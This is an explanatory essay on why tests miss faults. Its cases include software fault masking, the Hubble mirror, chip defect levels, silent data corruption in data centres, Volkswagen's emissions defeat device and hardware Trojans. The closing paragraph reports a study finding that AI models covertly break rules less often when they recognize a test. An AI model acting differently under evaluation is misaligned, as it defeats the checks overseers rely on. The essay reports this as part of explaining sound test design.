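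In 15 of the functions, a fault would have caused a failure in more than 1 percent of tests. Voas and colleagues recommended special attention for the other 43. Every function had scored as simple on cyclomatic complexity, a conventional measure that counts the independent paths through the code. Nobody knew of any faults in the 43 functions, so the results don't show that they contained faults or that faults there would have stayed hidden. Voas and Payne worked for the company that sold PISCES.

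### What a remainder hides

A programmer can sometimes predict where errors will disappear without running the program. Suppose an earlier mistake makes a variable *a* equal to 9 when it should be 7. If the next statement computes *a* + 1, the result is 10 instead of 8, and a test can catch it. If it computes *a* mod 2, the remainder after dividing by 2, the result is 1 either way. The remainder hides every error that changes *a* by an even number, which is about half of them if the wrong values are random.

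Voas and Miller measure this with the domain-to-range ratio, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. If *a* can be any whole number from 0 to 999, then *a* + 1 has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a ratio of 1. For *a* mod 2, the ratio is 1,000 to 2, or 500. A designer can often work out the ratio from the specification, before any code exists.

The evidence for the ratio is mixed. In *Investigating the Partial Relationship Between Testability and the Dynamic Range-to-Domain Ratio*, Al-Khanjari and Woodward (2003) inverted it, so that a high value should mean high testability, and calculated it from the values that occurred as a program ran. They compared it with the chance that a changed statement corrupts the state in eleven small C programs, and found a strong link for some programs and a weak one for others. For *a* mod *b*, with 40 different values of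 *b*, nearly every execution of a changed statement gave a different state, whatever the ratio was.

That result is less damaging to the ratio than it looks. Replacing the remainder with a sum almost always changes the answer, so the change is easy to see. But a remainder hides errors from earlier statements, and Al-Khanjari and Woodward did not test whether the ratio predicts this masking.

*An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) tested a similar idea by measuring how many bits of information a program destroys. For example, a program that multiplies two dice rolls has 36 equally likely inputs, which carry 5.17 bits. Its 18 possible outputs carry 4.04 bits, so it loses 1.13 bits, or 22 percent. Across 18 C programs, those that lost a larger share of their information also tended to let more errors vanish before the output, with a rank correlation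 of about 0.77 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The faults were again artificial.

Counting bits also corrects a weakness of the simple ratio. A function that reports whether *a* is 0 has the same ratio as *a* mod 2, with 1,000 possible inputs and two outputs. But it almost always answers "no", so it hides about 99.8 percent of errors if the right and wrong values of *a* are both random. Measured in bits, it loses 99.9 percent of the information in *a*, while *a* mod 2 loses 90 percent.

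### Showing more of the inner state

Voas and Miller therefore advise designers to put operations that reduce many values to a few, which programs often need, into a small number of simple modules. Those modules can then be checked by other means, such as proofs or exhaustive tests. They also advise having modules return more of their inner state to their users, so that errors can show up in more outputs.

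Their second recommendation conflicts with the established principle of information hiding. David Parnas argued in the 1970s that a module should hide the design decisions that are likely to change, so that changing one module doesn't force changes in others. Voas and Miller acknowledge the conflict and agree that hiding makes programs easier to move between machines and prevents mistakes at interfaces, but they think testability deserves some weight too.

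Suppose a warehouse module keeps a count of each product but tells other modules only whether the product is in stock. If a fault makes the count 480 instead of 500, the module still returns "yes" and its tests pass. Returning the count as well would expose the fault. But someone may then write a reordering program that relies on the count, and that program will need rewriting if the module later keeps separate counts for each building.

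Chip designers largely avoid the conflict because scan chains expose stored state only in test mode. A programmer can do something similar by giving the module an extra function that only its tests may call. This protects other modules, but the tests may still break when the programmer reorganizes the module's internals, even if its outputs are still correct.

### Assertions, logs and traces

An assertion is a statement in the code that a certain condition must hold at that point, and the program reports any violation as it runs. It checks a value where it arises, without exposing it elsewhere. In the warehouse module, an assertion might require the count to equal everything received minus everything shipped. It would catch the 480 even though the module still returned "yes". Hassan, Lindström and colleagues' review of 27 studies, *Testability and Software Robustness*, describes Bertolino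 and Strigini's similar point that observing a program's inner state can reveal a fault that has caused no failure.

The programmer also has to decide what happens when an assertion fails. Stopping the program is sensible in a test but may be disastrous in use, as the processor shutdown on Ariane 5 was.

Logs and traces record what happened so that someone can examine it later. A log contains messages written at points the programmer chose, and a trace records the program's steps in order. Recording everything soon takes a lot of storage. A service that handles 10,000 requests a second and writes ten 200-byte records for each produces about 1.7 terabytes a day. Keeping one request in a hundred reduces this to 17 gigabytes, but a fault that affects a single request each day then has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in the records on any given day.

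Recording also takes time, and in some programs the delay changes the result. Engineers call this the probe effect. Suppose one task writes the current speed to memory, which takes between 3 and 6 milliseconds, and another task reads it 5 milliseconds after the write starts. Occasionally the reader gets an old value. An engineer adds a logging statement that delays the read by 2 milliseconds, so it now happens at 7 milliseconds and always gets the new value. The fault no longer appears while the logging statement is in place.

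Hassan and colleagues report several remedies that Schütz proposed for real-time systems, whose results must arrive on time. Designers can monitor the system with separate hardware, which doesn't slow it down, or make the monitoring a permanent part of the system, so that its delays are the same in testing and in use. They can also combine the two. Permanent monitoring uses computing time for as long as the system runs, but it addresses Garlington's complaint about checks that a team removes before flight.

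Even then, repeating a test may give a different result, because tasks on several computers can run in a slightly different order each time. Schütz suggests describing a test by its significant events and then forcing the system to repeat them in the same order.

### The Hubble mirror

Choosing the right place to measure doesn't help if the instrument is wrong. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and within two months its operators found that it could not focus properly. It was supposed to concentrate 70 percent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but that much light was spread over a radius of 0.7. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the fault to the 2.4-metre main mirror, which its maker, Perkin-Elmer, had polished very precisely but too flat towards its edge.

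Opticians at Perkin-Elmer had checked the mirror's shape with a device called a reflective null corrector, which contained two small mirrors and a lens. They polished the mirror until it matched a pattern of light produced by the device. The distances between the device's parts had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre. To position the lens, an operator used a beam of light that was supposed to reflect off the end of a metal rod. The rod had a cap whose nonreflecting coating had broken away in one spot, and the beam most likely reflected off the cap instead. The lens ended up 1.3 millimetres too far from the small mirror below it.

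The adjusting screws could not move the lens as far as the measurement seemed to require. This was a warning, but someone added spacers, and Perkin-Elmer never rechecked the distances. The finished mirror matched the template more closely than the contract required, and more measurements with the same device would have given the same reassuring result.

Two other instruments showed the error. To align the equipment, the staff used a small optical unit that imitated a perfect mirror. It should have produced straight lines of light and dark, but the lines were distorted, and the staff blamed the unit. To measure the curvature at the mirror's centre, they used an older kind of null corrector, made only of lenses. It showed the same kind of distortion, and they dismissed it as less precise than the main device.

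The lens-only corrector was less precise than the main device, but easily precise enough to reveal the error in Hubble's mirror. That error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of red light, averaged over the mirror's surface, and NASA's investigators found that the lens-only corrector was accurate to better than 0.02 of a wavelength. The unit that imitated a perfect mirror was accurate to better than 0.14. Perkin-Elmer had reasoned that only a test as accurate as the main device was worth doing, so it didn't plan coarser tests that could have caught a gross mistake. A test of the whole telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly.

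Most of the test procedures didn't state the expected result, so inexperienced staff could not recognize a bad one. The company's quality inspectors could not enter the area where the equipment was assembled. Its design scientists and NASA's reviewers told the investigators that they had not known about the conflicting readings. The project was over budget, behind schedule and under threat of cancellation.

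NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a second main mirror in case the first was unsatisfactory. Kodak tested its mirror with two null correctors of different designs, and it matched both, but NASA launched the Perkin-Elmer mirror.

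## What a passed test shows

Hubble's main mirror passed its most precise test because the test equipment was faulty. Bad products also pass tests on sound equipment, because hardly any set of tests detects every possible fault. For chips, a short formula estimates how many faulty ones will pass, which are called test escapes. It uses only the yield (the share of chips produced without a fault) and the fault coverage (the share of possible faults that the tests detect).

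### How many bad chips get through

T. W. Williams, who worked with Eichelberger on LSSD, published the formula with N. C. Brown in 1981. Nakamura and colleagues derive it in a few steps, then extend it to unreliable self-tests.

Suppose a chip has *n* possible faults, and each occurs with the same small probability *p*, regardless of the others. A chip is sound only if it has none of them, so the yield is

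Y = (1 − p)^n

The tests detect *m* of the *n* faults, so the fault coverage is T = m/n. A chip that passes has none of those *m* faults. It is bad only if it has at least one of the other n − m. The defect level, meaning the share of bad chips among those that pass, is therefore

defect level = 1 − (1 − p)^(n − m)

Since n − m is the same as n × (1 − T), and (1 − p)^n is the yield, this becomes

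defect level = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

Take a chip with 10,000 possible faults, a yield of 80 percent and tests that detect 9,900 of the faults. The untested faults are a hundredth of the total, so a chip that passes is sound with probability 0.8^0.01, or 99.78 percent. About 2,230 of every million chips that pass are bad. Here is the number of bad chips per million for other cases:

| Fault coverage | Yield 50% | Yield 80% | Yield 95% |
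|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67,000 | 22,100 | 5,120 |
| 99% | 6,910 | 2,230 | 513 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |

The same tests let through about 13 times as many bad chips on a line with a 50 percent yield as on one with 95 percent. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the chips that pass.

Makers of commercial chips aim for about 100 bad chips per million, and makers of car chips aim for nearly none, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in that field. To reach 100 per million at a yield of 80 percent, the formula requires coverage of 99.955 percent. On the chip with 10,000 possible faults, the tests could miss only four. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) uses the same example but prints 99.55 percent, which would let through about 1,000 bad chips per million.

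### Why real chips depart from the formula

Under the formula, the defect level falls in a nearly straight line as coverage rises, reaching zero at full coverage. Measured defect levels usually drop steeply at first and then flatten out. De Sousa attributes much of the difference to clustering. Some chips have many faults and others none, partly because a single speck of dust can cause several faults.

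Clustering helps the tester, who needs to detect only one of a chip's faults to reject it. If the tests detect half of all faults, a chip with one fault has an even chance of passing, while a chip with eight has about a 1 in 256 chance.

*Fault Coverage Requirement in Production Testing of LSI Circuits* (Agrawal, Seth and Agrawal, 1982) measured this effect on 277 copies of a chip with about 25,000 transistors and a yield of about 7 percent, recording the test pattern on which each copy first failed. The first pattern covered only 5 percent of the stuck-at faults but rejected 41 percent of the chips. If faults occurred independently, as Williams and Brown assumed, it would have rejected about 12 percent. The results fitted an average of eight faults on each bad chip, whereas independent faults would give about three. Reducing bad chips to 1 percent of those that pass requires about 80 percent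 coverage under the clustered model and 99.6 percent under the Williams-Brown formula.

De Sousa developed a new formula that accounts for clustering and calculated that strong clustering would let a manufacturer leave about ten times as many faults untested. The average number of faults per chip is the same in that comparison, so the clustered chips also have a higher yield. If the yield is 80 percent in both cases, the new formula requires about 99.88 percent coverage instead of 99.955 percent, which allows two to three times as many untested faults.

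The formula can also underestimate the real defect level, because coverage counts every fault equally although some are much more likely than others. Suppose the tests miss 1 percent of the faults, but those faults cause 5 percent of the defects. At a yield of 80 percent, the formula should then use 95 percent coverage instead of 99, and the predicted number of bad chips rises from 2,230 to about 11,100 per million.

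Engineers also usually put stuck-at coverage into the formula. The formula then gives a defect level of zero at 100 percent coverage, although stuck-at tests miss most high-resistance shorts. De Sousa found it paradoxical that test engineers demanded complete stuck-at coverage at any cost and felt entirely safe once they had it.

### A program that passes a thousand tests

A factory can estimate its yield because it makes many copies of the same chip, but a software team has one program and wants to know whether it is faulty. If a test exposes a fault, the team fixes it and starts testing again, so the last evidence before release is a series of passed tests.

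Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, calculated how much evidence a series of passed tests provides. Their calculation starts from *P*, the probability before testing that the program is fault-free, and *h*, the program's testability, which is the probability that it would fail any one test if it were faulty.

A fault-free program passes every test. A faulty one passes *N* tests in a row with probability (1 − h)^N. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, a program that has passed all *N* tests is fault-free with probability

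P / (P + (1 − P) × (1 − h)^N)

The next run fails only if the program is faulty and the fault shows, so its chance of failing is the probability that the program is faulty times *h*, the chance that a fault shows in any one run. This assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the test inputs resemble those in real use.

For a program with an even chance of being fault-free at the start, 1,000 passed tests give these results:

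| Chance that a faulty version fails one test | Chance that a faulty version passes all 1,000 | Chance that the program is fault-free | Chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 52.5% | 4.75 × 10^−5 |
| 0.001 | 36.8% | 73.1% | 2.7 × 10^−4 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 4.3 × 10^−7 |

With a testability of 0.0001, passing the tests is almost no evidence that a program is fault-free, but even a faulty program rarely fails. At 0.001, a program that passes is more likely to be fault-free than at 0.0001, yet its next run is almost six times as likely to fail, because more than a third of faulty programs still pass and they fail ten times as often. At 0.01, the tests catch practically every faulty program, so the next run of a program that passes has almost no risk of failure.

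The chance that the next run fails is highest at a testability of about 0.0013, where a faulty program would fail slightly more than once in 1,000 tests on average. If the program has only a 10 percent chance of being fault-free at the start, the peak moves to a testability of about 0.0021 and the chance of failure there rises to about 1,100 in a million. More tests move the peak to a lower testability, so a team can plan enough tests that any further increase in testability lowers that chance.

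Voas, whose PISCES tool estimates testability, and his coauthors had argued that designers should write software that is more likely to fail if it has a fault. Bertolino and Strigini warn that this advice can be dangerous. Most large programs contain faults but are still useful because those faults seldom cause a failure. Making a faulty program fail more often makes its faults easier to find, but it also harms users if the tests miss one.

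They also criticize how Voas and coauthors report the result of a series of passed tests. If a faulty program would pass the whole series only 5 percent of the time, the usual claim is 95 percent confidence that the program is fault-free. Suppose a company tests 10,000 programs this way and 200 are fault-free. All 200 pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has a probability of 200/690, or 29 percent, of being fault-free. The confidence figure would also be the same whether the program came from the best company in the business or from notoriously incompetent developers.

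A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an AI-generated plan also needs to know how often that planner's plans are sound and how often such a review would expose an unsound one, but few reviewers know either.

Both numbers are hard to estimate for software, too. A team can estimate *P* from its record on similar programs and from inspections or proofs. To estimate *h*, it must know what the remaining faults are like. Artificial faults may be realistic enough for small procedures, but many failures in large, mature systems come from subtle mismatches between modules, which are hard to imitate. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that there is no trustworthy way to measure testability for software that needs extremely high reliability.

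Debugging also changes *h*. Tests tend to expose the faults that cause failures most often, so once a team has fixed those, the remaining faults are harder to find. Passing the same tests again is weaker evidence than at the start. Bertolino and Strigini suggest shifting the mix of test inputs towards those most likely to expose the remaining faults as debugging proceeds.

The calculation is still useful because the alternative, estimating a failure rate from tests alone, can take impractically long. Suppose a control program runs 20 times a second for ten years, or about 6.3 billion runs, and its owner wants a 99 percent chance that it never fails in that time. If failures are independent, the program may fail no more than about once in 630 billion runs. After *N* tests without a failure, a method that treats the program as a closed box can support an estimate of only about one failure in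 *N* runs, so the tests would take about 1,000 years at the same speed. A 99 percent probability that the program has no faults would meet the requirement without an estimate of the failure rate.

### Revealing faults without causing failures

Bertolino and Strigini propose separating two probabilities that Voas's definition of testability combines. The chance that a faulty program gives a wrong result in use should be low, and the chance that a test reveals the fault should be high. Checking the program's internal state as well as its output can raise the second without raising the first.

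Suppose a fault makes the output wrong in one run in 10,000 but corrupts the internal state in one run in 100. If the tests look only at the output, the first row of the table applies. If they also detect every corrupted state, they are as likely to reveal the fault as the tests in the last row, though a faulty program still fails only once in 10,000 runs. After 1,000 passed tests, the chance that the next run fails is then 4.3 × 10^−9, compared with 4.75 × 10^−5 when the tests look only at the output. If the tests detect only half of the corrupted states, the chance is about 6.6 × 10^−7.

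Scan chains follow the same principle, because they expose a chip's inner state without making the chip more likely to fail in use. For software, Bertolino and Strigini recommend assertions, tools that record a program's steps, and designs that tolerate their own errors. One such design runs three independently written versions of a program and takes a majority vote. If one version gives a wrong answer, the vote hides it from the user, but a tester can find it by comparing the three answers.

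The hard part is choosing which variables to watch and stating what their values should be. A team that removes the checks before release ships different code from what it tested, which is the problem Garlington described. The team can guard against this by running both versions on the same inputs and investigating any difference.

### Test escapes in Google's data centres

Companies with very large numbers of servers can count their test escapes, the chips that pass their tests but turn out to be bad. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million computing chips at Google are test escapes, while the industry target is 100 to 500. The figure covers the chips' whole lifetime and is about the same for every type of chip. It excludes chips that Google replaced because of design errors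 or faults in analog circuits.

About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently, meaning a program finishes normally with a wrong result and no warning. Across 11 server types, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer types were not clearly better. These are minimum figures because the tests that find such chips are incomplete. Computer Architecture Today gives the same rate, about one processor in 1,000, for Meta, Google and Alibaba.

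Engineers at Meta traced one computing error to a single processor core, Core 59. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, the core correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^52 as 142, but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1^53.

Google found most of its defective machines only after they had started work. For one server type that it uses in large numbers, the figures were:

| How Google found the defect | Share | Machines per million |
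|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any work | 12% | 479 |
| Later tests, in idle time or with the machine out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks inside important software services | 10% | 393 |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed, and each method costs more than the one before. The method in the last row required software engineers to add extensive checks to their own programs, and some of the data may already have been wrong.

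The largest group came from signals that nobody had designed as chip tests. For example, Google looks for machines whose operating system keeps crashing on the same core. A software bug would normally cause crashes on many cores, but always in the same function. Google therefore suspects a core if it accounts for at least 80 percent of a machine's crashes, with at least five crashes in 30 days and in at least three different functions. More than 70 percent of the cores that met this rule silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10 percent were false alarms.

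Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing those that look most informative. The makers could not reproduce the problem in 36 percent of them. Another 29 percent failed tests they had once passed, so the defect had grown since they left the factory. The Williams-Brown formula cannot predict these failures because it counts only faults present at the time of the test. In 18 percent, the maker found a gap in its tests and closed it, and in 10 percent it knew of a gap but had no successful test for it. The remaining 7 percent were damaged on the way.

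### Why the tests miss these defects

Many escapes appear to come from marginal defects, which cause errors only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed within the chip's normal range. In chips made with recent processes, a transistor may have several parallel channels called fins. If one fin is defective, the transistor can still switch, but more weakly. The chip may then pass a stuck-at test run at a voltage where the defect causes no error.

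What a passed test shows also depends on the input data. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has 2^32 input combinations, which take 4.3 seconds to try at a billion a second. For two 32-bit numbers, trying every combination at that rate would take about 585 years, even at a single voltage and temperature.

Fault models make such exhaustive tests unnecessary, but Mitra and colleagues argue that they match real defects poorly. They cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, scan tests caught more than 90 percent of the defective chips they detected by luck, meaning that the values the fault models required could not explain the detection. So high coverage of a fault model may accompany good results without causing them, and it gives little assurance about defects that the tests did not happen to catch.

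More detailed models require data on which defects occur and how much resistance each adds. These data are often unavailable, and simulating the defects everywhere in a large chip takes too much computing, so such models often cover only defects inside standard building blocks. Test software also rarely accounts for operating conditions thoroughly. The slowest path through a gate can change with the voltage, so a pattern that tests the slowest path at one voltage may miss the slowest path at another.

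Chipmakers have little time to test each chip. Semiconductor Engineering reports that they run system-level tests of 40 to 60 minutes on every server chip, while Mitra and colleagues say that more than several minutes per chip is often considered impractical. Among chips that silently corrupt data, Google measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If errors came at a steady rate, an hour of testing would expose a typical bad chip less than one time in a thousand.

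Longer tests don't help if nobody checks the answers. An operating system can start and run on a defective chip without any sign of trouble. *SDCs in the Wild*, a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports a similar problem with graphics processors that train language models. It studies 23 defective processors from a large production cluster and reports that, in the team's experience, the usual artificial test programs miss more than 60 percent of defective devices. The paper also found that the errors depended heavily on the data and that many arose as the hardware aged.

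Mitra and colleagues see little evidence that scan testing would miss these chips if it used the right patterns and conditions. They favour improving the scan tests that already run in data centres, such as Intel's In-Field Scan, because tests there can run for far longer than is practical in a factory. They also see promise in a method that tests small physical regions of a chip almost exhaustively, without assuming how each defect behaves. This method may need 10 to 100 times as many patterns, and it does not yet cover defects that depend on timing or on the order of operations.

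### Running each instruction twice

Real programs exercise a processor in ways that artificial tests do not, but most have no list of correct answers to check against. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use almost any program as a test. The tool, developed at Stanford and Google, rewrites a program so that the processor repeats many of its instructions on the same inputs and compares the two results.

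Even a permanent defect can give different answers when the same calculation runs twice. Vavelidou and colleagues show this with a simulated processor in which one internal signal is stuck at 1. The signal is supposed to report that a number has arrived and is ready for use. The program loads a number from memory and then multiplies by it twice. The first multiplication starts before the number arrives and uses 0 instead. By the second, the number has arrived, so the result is correct and comparing the two results exposes the fault.

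In a real processor, the outcome can also depend on the electrical state left by earlier instructions. A defect that gives the same wrong answer every time is relatively easy to catch in the factory, so the defects that escape tend to be inconsistent. In 24 percent of the cases that the tool caught on a group of confirmed-defective servers, both results were wrong and differed from each other.

The researchers tried the tool on more than 3,000 servers that Google had set aside as suspect or defective. They first applied it to cpu-check, a Google test program that already checks its own final results. The repeated instructions exposed 89 defective servers, 39 percent more than the 64 exposed by the program's own checks. Fifty-eight servers failed both kinds of check, 31 failed only the repeated-instruction checks, and six failed only the original ones. Those six may have had consistent errors,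 or errors in instructions that the tool cannot safely repeat. Ordinary data-centre programs, which had no checks of their own, exposed 11 more servers once the tool had rewritten them.

The gain comes from observing errors before later steps of the calculation can hide them, as in Bertolino and Strigini's remedy. Comparing every repeated arithmetic instruction makes the program take about 2.2 times as long. Comparing only every eighth makes it take about 1.6 times as long, and this still exposed nearly all the defective servers in the smaller group.

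The experiment also casts doubt on shorter and more targeted tests. Of 14 servers studied closely, only one showed its error when the researchers ran the failing instruction by itself, even with inputs that had failed before. In 13 of 22 cases at Google, the only program that exposed a server was not the one that used the failing instruction most. This conflicts with *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded from Alibaba's servers that a test finds a defect when it uses the faulty instruction often. Vavelidou and colleagues think the instructions that run just before the failing one matter more than how often it is used.

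These results do not show what share of all defective servers the tool finds. Google had set the machines aside because of earlier tests, crashes or complaints, so the sample favours defects that other methods can already detect. The researchers had also reserved 20 servers that had each failed at least one test by Google or the processor's maker. On six of them, neither the researchers' tool nor cpu-check found anything wrong.

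## When the designer works against the test

The defects that got past Google's tests were accidental, so longer and more varied tests should find more of them. But a designer who wants a bad product to pass can study the test in advance and tailor the product to it. Repeating that test then adds almost no evidence that the product is good.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a car model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It must submit measurements of the car's nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that harm health, from a standard laboratory test. A driver runs the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also means the carmaker knows in advance exactly how the car will move during the test.

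Volkswagen used software to cheat US emissions tests, as it admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In 2006 its supervisors realized that a new 2.0-litre diesel engine could not both meet the stricter nitrogen oxide limit due in 2007 and attract enough American buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognized the published driving schedules used in the tests. When the driving matched one, the engine ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise, it ran in a mode that made the emission controls much less effective. Some engineers objected in autumn 2006, and a supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught.

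Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a 3.0-litre engine that cleans its exhaust with a urea solution. Its software injected less of the solution on the road than in the test. The cars could then have a smaller urea tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services, all of which helped to sell them.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' 2.0-litre cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was misidentifying ordinary driving as a test, and that long periods in test mode were straining the exhaust system. They changed the software so that each car started in road mode, and so that it also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests, since nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in new cars and, during maintenance, in cars already sold. It told regulators and customers that the update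 was an improvement.

Measurements from outside the certification system exposed the software, though their sponsor was not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

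For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues connected portable instruments to each car's exhaust and drove the cars on Californian highways, city streets and a mountain road. The two Volkswagens also went through the standard test on rollers at the California air regulator's laboratory. The limit was about 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

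| Car | Standard laboratory test | Road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW with urea injection | no test | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The laboratory's instruments were accurate, unlike the device that misled the makers of Hubble's mirror. The car behaved differently on the rollers, so a more precise instrument or more repetitions would have given the same low figures. The researchers found the excess with portable equipment because they used it where the software detected no test and left the car in road mode.

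Some innocent explanations were already weak. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so the road figures should have been lower. The researchers had also compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments during standard tests of one of the Volkswagens. Before choosing the cars, they had checked each one's diagnostic system and found no fault codes, but the carmaker had designed that system too.

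Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that, in one Volkswagen, the periodic burning-off of soot from a filter interfered with the catalyst. California's regulator then asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than a year Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models, and on 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the software two weeks later. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit and the number of cars at about 590,000, including the 3.0-litre models. Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

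For the 3.0-litre engine, regulators relied first on the designer's word and later on their own measurements. In January 2015, California's regulator withheld approval of the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the 2.0-litre cars' problem. Audi gave that assurance in March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day.

On 25 September, EPA (2015) told carmakers in a letter to expect tests beyond the standard ones, under any conditions likely in normal use. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," EPA official Grundler said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. California's regulator also devised new driving cycles. Less than six weeks later, the California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015) reported that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg had behaved like the cars with the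 software Volkswagen had admitted using. Volkswagen publicly denied this the same day, but Audi conceded it on 19 November.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) already allowed EPA to test any vehicle using driving cycles other than the published ones, so the agency did not need a new law.

### Chips altered during manufacture

Many firms send their chip designs to another company's factory. Someone there could add or replace a few logic cells so that the chip leaks information or stops working on command. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan.

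Production tests are poorly suited to finding a hardware Trojan. The test generator works from the original design, so it writes no patterns for a gate that the design does not contain. The tests can cover every fault in the model and still miss the extra gate. Someone who alters a chip on purpose can also design the change so that the self-test signature stays the same. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes this danger and warns that the factory can also alter circuitry that a designer adds to detect alterations.

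Another approach measures signals the chip gives off as it works, such as its power use. According to the same paper, this typically detects only alterations larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, the smallest detectable alteration would be about 150 cells.

A microscope can reveal a change to a single cell of a chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) compared four manufactured chips with their design files. Each chip came from a different generation of manufacturing technology, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them made ten changes at random positions in each design file instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The people searching did not know what to look for or where. They milled and etched away the back of each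 chip, photographed its cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the file.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

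The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of which Puschner and colleagues attribute to dust or debris. On the smallest chip, an engineer would have to examine 367 suspicious cells to find seven real changes, a modest job after a day and a half of imaging.

A real attacker's changes would be harder to catch than random changes to a file, because the attacker could choose replacement cells that look very similar to the originals. The method destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If a factory altered one chip in a hundred, a buyer who examined ten would have less than a 10 percent chance of including an altered one. The comparison would also miss a Trojan that the designer had put into the design file, because the chip would match the file.

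Because test access can itself leak secret keys, chip makers often lock it before the chips go into use.

### Letting the checker choose the measurements

Volkswagen knew the official emissions test years before it finished the engine, but it did not know which Californian roads Thompson and colleagues would drive on. When a designer might be dishonest, the checker should therefore choose the measurements, and do so after the design is fixed.

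Suppose a design should pass 20 checks, but the checker has time for only five. If the designer knows which five, a bad design that meets only 15 of the 20 always passes the inspection, because the designer can make sure the five are among the 15. A planner that picks its own checkpoints has the same advantage.

Now suppose the checker draws five at random once the design is fixed. The first check has 15 chances in 20 of being one that the design satisfies. If it is, the second has 14 chances in 19, and so on:

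15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16 = 0.194

The bad design now passes about 19 percent of the time, although the checker does no more work than before. The chance of passing depends on how widespread the design's failures are and on how many checks the checker draws:

| Checks the design satisfies | Passes 5 random checks | Passes 10 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 15 of 20 | 19.4% | 1.6% |
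| 18 of 20 | 55.3% | 23.7% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% | 50% |

Random checks are good at catching a design that fails in many conditions, as Volkswagen's cars did, but poor at catching one that fails in a single rare condition, such as a chip that malfunctions only on command.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 checks include conditions in which the design fails. Twenty different driving schedules on rollers would catch nothing if the software could recognize the rollers from the motionless steering wheel alone. Even a road test can miss the problem if it covers only easy motorway routes. Thompson and colleagues drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but were below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to about 120 kilometres an hour.

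The product must also be unable to detect when it is being tested. AI models can detect tests too. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models covertly broke rules less often when they recognized a test.

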